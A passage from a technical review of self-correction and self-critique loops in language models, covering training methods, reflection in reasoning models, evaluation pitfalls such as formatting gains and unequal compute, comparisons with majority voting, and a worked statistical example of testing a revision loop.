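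The training raised MATH-500 accuracy from 50.4 to 57.6 percent before any critique, and refinement then added 0.2 points, or one problem. On GSM8K, training added 2.1 points and refinement added 1.6. After training on repairs alone, refinement lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.0 to 88.2 percent because the model was still a poor critic. Refinement also hurt a model trained on only the first round of data, cutting its MATH-500 accuracy from 53.2 to 41.2 percent. Although that model caught 94 percent of wrong answers, more than a third of its flags were false alarms.

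A separate monitor can fall out of date as the reasoner improves. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) updated both together over three rounds, using models with at most 2 billion parameters. The monitor scores each step, and the program marks the largest drop in score as the likely first error. The reasoner then completes the solution several times from just before that step and from just after it. If any completion from one of these points reaches the right answer, the program labels the steps up to that point as correct. It retrains the monitor on these labels, then uses the monitor's scores to choose which solutions the reasoner should imitate.

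Updating the monitor along with the reasoner reduced the monitor's errors slightly. On GSM8K with the smallest model, the monitor's provisional labels were wrong for 58.7 percent of the newest reasoner's solutions with an old monitor and 54.6 percent with a new one. SAPO's main tests measure the reasoner's answers without a correction loop, so they show how useful a monitor is during training but not when the model is in use.

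| Method | What it trains | Labels | Held-out tasks (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Two successive attempts | Answer key or tests | HumanEval: 52.4 → 64.6 between attempts |
| S²R | Alternating solutions and verdicts | Answer key, and filtered verdicts from existing models | StrategyQA: 61.1 → 90.8; MMLU-Pro science and mathematics: 46.0 → 50.0, before and after training |
| ReVISE | Whether to stop or refine, and how to refine | Answer key and reference solutions | Main tests cover the same kinds of mathematics as training |
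| Critic-CoT | Criticism of each step, and repair | Answer key, with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and the model | StrategyQA: 78.0 → 80.1; AGIEval exams: 59.8 → 63.7, from refinement |
| SAPO | A reasoner and a separate monitor | Answer key, applied to completions from chosen steps | MATH: 21.0 → 24.2 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with plain imitation |

Of the methods covered here, only SCoRe and Critic-CoT have held-out results that separate the effect of correction from that of a better first answer. S²R's gain on StrategyQA looks much larger, but the instruction-trained version of the same model scored 81.2 percent without S²R. With all three models, SAPO did slightly worse on MATH than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, SAPO did better than GRPO with two of the models and matched it with the third.

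All five methods depend on answers that a program can check. A proof can reach a right conclusion through a bad argument, so checking its final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a proof monitor and a proof writer in alternation, and rewards the writer for finding and fixing its own faults before it finishes. It also checks whether the faults the monitor reports are real, to reduce false alarms.

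### Do reasoning models correct themselves as they go?

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Their long responses often contain "wait" or "let me check", followed by a recheck of earlier work, so part of the self-critique loop already happens inside the reasoner's call.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models' responses to mathematics problems, with 3,427 responses from each model. They located every point where a response reached a candidate answer and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

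Checking can be useful even when it usually confirms the first answer, because most of those answers were right and needed no correction. Removing the reflections is a better test of their value than counting confirmations. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30 percent fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. On the 2025 AIME competition, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

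Their method misses corrections that happen before the first candidate answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in checks of intermediate results. About 85 to 95 percent of Qwen3-8B's checks only confirmed what it had already written. Their system compares each new check with similar past ones and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. This cut token use by up to 20.3 percent at about the same accuracy. The system doesn't interrupt changes of strategy, since those may rescue a failing attempt.

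*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines more than a million responses from small models during reinforcement learning. The models changed strategy in about 6.3 percent of responses. These changes did not become more common with training and usually went with lower accuracy. That doesn't show that the changes did harm, because a model may change strategy mostly when it is already failing. The models were also much weaker than DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers asked for a second pass on high-entropy answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, so an outer loop still helped these models.

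*FoE* (2026) argues that the first solution in a reasoning model's response is the best. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) is more favourable to long reasoning. It took responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, cut them off at points about 1,000 tokens apart, and had the model answer 100 times from each point. In responses that had ended correctly, the chance of success generally rose as the response went on, with occasional drops. Some rise is inevitable when only successful responses are included, and the rise could come from ordinary progress as well as from corrections.

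Kang and colleagues' training experiments help explain why long, reflective responses make good training data even though most reflections change nothing. Models trained to imitate responses cut off at the sixth candidate answer scored about 4 points higher than models trained on responses cut off at the first. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. Varying the share of training examples with a successful correction from 0 to 100 percent did not consistently change how often the models fixed their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers in two other models, by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

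### What an outer loop still adds

Current reasoning models usually gain little from revising their answers without feedback. *RefineBench* (2025) had models revise their answers over several turns and scored them against checklists. Proprietary reasoning models gained between 0 and 2.6 points, and most others stayed level or lost up to 2.5. All of these models scored below 32 percent, so they had room to improve. When feedback told them what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3 percent by the third turn and o3-mini 98.2 percent by the fifth. The models could make the repairs but couldn't tell which ones their answers needed. The feedback came from the scoring checklist, so it was close to an oracle label.

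Gains also tend to stop early. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one round of refinement raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's GPQA score from 53.3 to 55.2 percent, and two more rounds lowered it to about 54. Liu and Meng's results were similarly mixed, with a gain for o3-mini and a loss for GPT-5.

The larger gains described earlier, from the olympiad pipeline and the loop around Claude Sonnet 4.6, required more than asking the model to look again. Most new systems go further by using outside checks, such as running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that almost every new system it covers bases its criticism on such checks, and that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare.

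## How should a loop be tested, and does it beat simply sampling more answers?

On problems with a single right answer, majority voting usually does at least as well as an unaided self-critique loop that uses the same amount of computation. Many published gains come from comparing a loop to a single sampled answer, which takes far less computation, or from giving the loop some other advantage.

### Ways a test can flatter a loop

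Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise its own answers improves them on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where answers are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Correction also worked when models had reliable outside feedback or had been trained on large sets of examples.

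They set aside several positive results because the tests favoured the loop. RCI's original experiments used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, which hid any harm from revising right ones. Huang and colleagues had found that such gains disappeared without the answer key.

Other tests started from a needlessly weak first answer. In some Self-Refine experiments, the first prompt contained wrong instructions or examples, while the revision prompts were sound. In studies of toxic language, the request for harmless text often appeared only in the revision prompt. RARR, a system that checks a model's claims on the web, searched only after the model had answered, although the same search could have improved the first answer. A code interpreter, by contrast, can help only after the first answer, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

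A system tested this way may still be useful, but the test can't show that revision improves a good first answer. Kamoi and colleagues' checklist therefore depends on what a study claims.

| Claim | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Any claim about self-correction | A stated question and no correct answers inside the loop; ideally, a separate measure of error detection |
| The model can improve its answers unaided | A strong first prompt, with the same model and information for both answers |
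| The model can improve its answers with outside help | A strong first prompt, with the same tools and training available for the first answer wherever possible |
| The loop is better than other methods | Strong competing methods with a comparable amount of computation |

The checklist also covers negative results. A study that reports failure should use a strong revision prompt and state whether it left out tools that a real system would have.

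### Repaired formatting

A revision can raise the score just by giving the model another chance to write an answer that the scoring program can read, for example if it ran out of tokens the first time. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer:

change in accuracy = content change + format gains − format losses

The content change is the number of answers fixed minus the number spoiled, counting only questions where the program could read both answers. Format gains are right answers that replaced unreadable ones, and format losses are right answers that became unreadable. All three are given as shares of the total number of questions.

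The tests covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Changes in format accounted for 13.8 of those points and changes in content for 0.7. Twelve combinations gained at least 3 points, and in 11 of them changes in content added less than 1 point. The exception used a set of short trivia questions, and 3.0 of its 3.3 points came from content.

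Formatting can also make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K accuracy by 6.8 points with prompts that often led the model to run out of tokens, but raised it by 1.0 point with better prompts and a higher token limit. The change due to the content of the answers, rather than their formatting, was −0.3 points in both tests. When the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first responses from the first test, the model gave the right answer for 63.5 percent of them, whereas full revision had recovered only 19.2 percent.

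A right answer that replaces an unreadable one might still reflect better reasoning. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both responses and forced the model to end each with only an option letter or a number. The 14.5-point gain on MMLU shrank to 5.3 points, which is still above the content change of 0.7 points, so format accounts for between 63 and 95 percent of the gain. In the six combinations where at least 8 percent of first answers were unreadable, forcing the format closed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the total change and the content change.

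Two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained 8 to 27.5 points in five tests, but changes to the content of their answers had no net effect on the score in any of them. Between 22 and 49 percent of their first answers were unreadable, so these tests mostly measured the effect of the token limit. The smallest models did change the content of readable answers, and those changes lowered their scores by 2.3 to 5.3 points in five of six tests.

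### What the same tokens would buy

An equal-token comparison measures a loop's accuracy against that of a majority vote using the same number of tokens. The loop's total covers every call, including critiques, monitor reports and rejected attempts. Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls, so comparing it with a single answer gives only weak evidence about whether criticism helps.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran this comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model answered every question 16 times, so Mirzaei could calculate the accuracy of a vote among any number of answers up to 16, and compare each method with a vote that used the same measured compute. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

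| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Vote at the same cost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.7% | 543 | 67.9% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.7) |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Reflexion, forced to retry three times | 63.3% | 3,206 | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 71.3% | 4,335 | 73.7% | −2.4 (−6.2 to 1.2) |

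Self-Refine generated almost five times as much text as a single answer but was no more accurate. Across all sizes and both benchmarks, no method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods did reliably worse in ten, or in two after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. With 150 questions, the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 5 or 6 points, so small benefits remain possible.

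The most direct comparison took the same eight answers and either let the model choose the best one or had the program take the most common one. Letting the 1.5-billion-parameter model choose lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. With the largest model, the losses were 2.0 and 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. The losses shrank mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When it disagreed and exactly one of the two answers was right, its choice was right only 20 percent of the time on GSM8K and 33 percent on MATH-500, though there were few such cases.

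These figures count only the tokens the model writes. To choose among eight solutions, the model has to reread them all, so it reads about 1.3 tokens for every token it writes, compared with about 0.3 for voting. Counting input therefore widened the gap for the smaller models. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) likewise reports that self-refinement gains little for the tokens it uses, and that voting does at least as well as debate.

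A loop can also look efficient because it rarely revises. When Reflexion relied on the model's own verdict to decide whether to retry, the smallest model marked all 300 of its answers correct, so the loop never made a second attempt. It scored well for the compute it used because it produced only one answer per question. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that Self-Refine's critic accepted the first draft on most questions. A test should therefore record how often the loop revises.

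### A longer first answer

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion from Mirzaei. In their tests of open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters, a sequence of attempts, each building on the last, beat voting over independent answers in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7 percent on the 2025 AIME competition with six successive attempts and 30.0 percent with a vote over six independent answers.

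Larger models may be better at refining their work, but the comparison didn't equalise computation. Both methods had a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt but may have used different numbers of tokens, and each later attempt in the chain also had to read the earlier ones. The limit may also have favoured the chain, because the next attempt can continue work that was cut off at 4,096 tokens, while an independent answer cut off there stays unfinished.

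*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a token limit matters. The researchers had Qwen3-4B solve MATH-500 problems and then check its answers, either every time or only when a gate predicted that checking would fix an error. They also tried doubling the token limit for the first answer.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens read and written | Right answers spoiled, as a share of all questions |
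|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Always check | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check when the gate predicts a repair | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First answer, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

The longer first answer had nearly the same accuracy as the gated loop and used 28 percent fewer tokens. Without the last row, checking would seem to add about 17 points. Results on GSM8K were similar. On CommonSenseQA, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 percent, while a vote over five answers raised it to 78.4 percent but used about five times the compute.

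Dip and colleagues recommend setting the limit for the first answer before adding a loop. Selective checking can then be worthwhile where users need a record of explicit checks or a low risk of turning right answers into wrong ones. *BudgetVerify* (2026) also supports selective checking. On financial questions, choosing how much to verify each answer gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens than verifying every answer at the same level.

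A loop with a very small budget may run out of tokens before it answers. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini financial questions with budgets from 250 to 42,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a single call was right 18 percent of the time, while a system that planned, checked and repaired its answer scored near zero. That system overtook the single call between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. This doesn't show that the loop beats sampling, because a single call can't use a large budget as well as a vote over several sampled answers can.

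### Equal attempts, unequal computation

*Refining Over Resampling* combines self-critique with sampling. The model writes eight independent solutions and refines each one over four rounds, and the program then takes a vote. In each round, the model makes three calls per solution, to continue or rewrite it, criticise it and correct it. The main comparison is with a vote over eight unrefined solutions, which takes 8 calls, while the refined version takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104.

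The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Model | Vote over eight | Refine, then vote | Extra TFLOPs | Points gained per 1,000 extra TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 2,624 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 728 | 17.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 2,184 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 3,257 | 1.4 |

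Refinement had higher average accuracy than voting with every model. But the last column, points per extra TFLOP, is positive whenever the method that uses more computation scores higher, so it doesn't show that refinement used the computation better than a larger vote would have. If sampling eight answers takes eight times as much computation as one ordinary answer, the published figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 21 to 34 times as much for the other models. With the same computation as refinement, a vote would have included roughly 50 to 270 answers, depending on the model.

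The paper acknowledges that this isn't an equal-budget comparison. It argues that extra samples mostly repeat the same few approaches, and finds only about 2.5 distinct groups among 32 solutions to a typical 2024 AIME problem. A vote over 270 answers might therefore gain little, but the paper doesn't test this.

Most of the gain also remained without the critique. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with a vote over eight answers, 58.0 percent with the full method, and 55.6 percent when the corrector saw the reasoning but no critique. The low starting score is another reason for doubt, because in Mirzaei's test the instruction-trained version of this model scored 58.0 percent on a sample of the same benchmark with a vote over eight answers and no refinement.

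### A worked test on 500 problems

In this invented example, a developer has 500 problems with known answers and a loop that revises each answer once. The developer did not use these problems to write the prompts or fit the gate. Before the test, the developer raises the token limit until longer first answers stop helping, and makes sure the scoring program can read the answers.

The developer then runs the loop on every problem and records whether each answer was right before and after revision.

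| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 325 | 25 | 350 |
| Wrong at first | 45 | 105 | 150 |

The loop corrects 45 of the 150 initially wrong answers, a recovery rate of 30 percent (95 percent interval: 23 to 38 percent). It makes 25 of the 350 initially correct answers wrong, a harm rate of 7.1 percent (95 percent interval: 4.9 to 10.3 percent). Accuracy rises from 70 to 74 percent.

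McNemar's test shows whether that rise could easily be chance. It ignores the 430 answers whose correctness didn't change and looks at the 70 that did. If revision were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, the number of fixes would behave like the number of heads in 70 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would happen about 2 percent of the time. For a quick approximation, the developer can calculate

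(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval for the gain is 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the size of the gain is still quite uncertain even with 500 problems.

The developer should also check whether formatting explains the result. If the program had been unable to read 15 of the 45 repaired answers at first, the loop would have fixed the content of only 30 answers and spoiled 25, a gain of 1 point that could easily be chance. A better first prompt would then be the remedy. In the rest of this example, the program could read every answer.

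A first answer uses 1,000 tokens, counting input and output, and a revision uses another 2,000, so always revising uses as many tokens as a vote over three answers. The gate allows 120 revisions, which fix 38 answers and spoil 6.

| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 350 | 70.0% | 1,000 |
| Always revise | 370 | 74.0% | 3,000 |
| Revise when the gate allows it | 382 | 76.4% | 1,480 |
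| Vote over three answers | 376 | 75.2% | 3,000 |

McNemar's test works for any two policies on the same problems. The developer counts the problems that only one of them got right.

| Comparison | Only the first policy right | Only the second policy right | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always revise, never revise | 45 | 25 | 2% |
| Gate, never revise | 38 | 6 | Under 0.1% |
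| Gate, always revise | 19 | 7 | 3% |
| Always revise, vote | 30 | 36 | 54% |
| Gate, vote | 33 | 27 | 52% |

Making five comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by five, the next smallest by four, and so on. After the correction, only the p-value for the gate's gain over never revising stays below 5 percent.

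Always revising has no clear advantage here. It uses three times as many tokens as a single answer and scores slightly below the vote. The gate does about as well as the vote with half the tokens. With the gate's token budget, a vote would have only one full answer and part of another. Even a second full answer wouldn't help, because the program would have to pick at random whenever the two disagreed.

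### When to deploy and when to test again

The loop is worth deploying if it reliably beats the best single answer and either beats an equal-cost vote or matches a more expensive one. Before the test, the developer needs to set how far below the more expensive vote the loop can score and still count as matching it. Here the gate scored 1.2 points above the vote, with an interval from −1.8 to 4.2. A developer willing to give up 2 points to halve the token bill could therefore deploy it. One who needs the fastest response might still prefer the vote, because the program can request all three answers at once.

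The harm rate needs its own limit, because users may mind losing a right answer more than they value gaining another. The gate made 6 of 350 right answers wrong, or 1.7 percent, but the confidence interval extends to 3.7 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the developer needs to test more problems before deciding.

Majority voting doesn't work for tasks such as writing a summary, which have no exact answers to count. Mirzaei suggests that self-criticism may compare better on these tasks. Testing this would require human ratings or another measure of quality, and would mean comparing self-criticism with alternatives such as picking one of several drafts.

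A loop needs a new test whenever the model, the prompts, the token limit, the scoring program or the mix of problems changes. With the rates in this example, always revising would lower a new model's accuracy if more than about 81 percent of its first answers were right. For the gated loop, the threshold would be about 94 percent.

Between tests, the developer can track figures that don't require an answer key, such as the share of answers the loop revises, the share the program can't read and the average token count. The gate revised 24 percent of answers in the test. If it revised 35 percent of the next 500, or none, the developer should label a fresh sample and measure the recovery and harm rates again.
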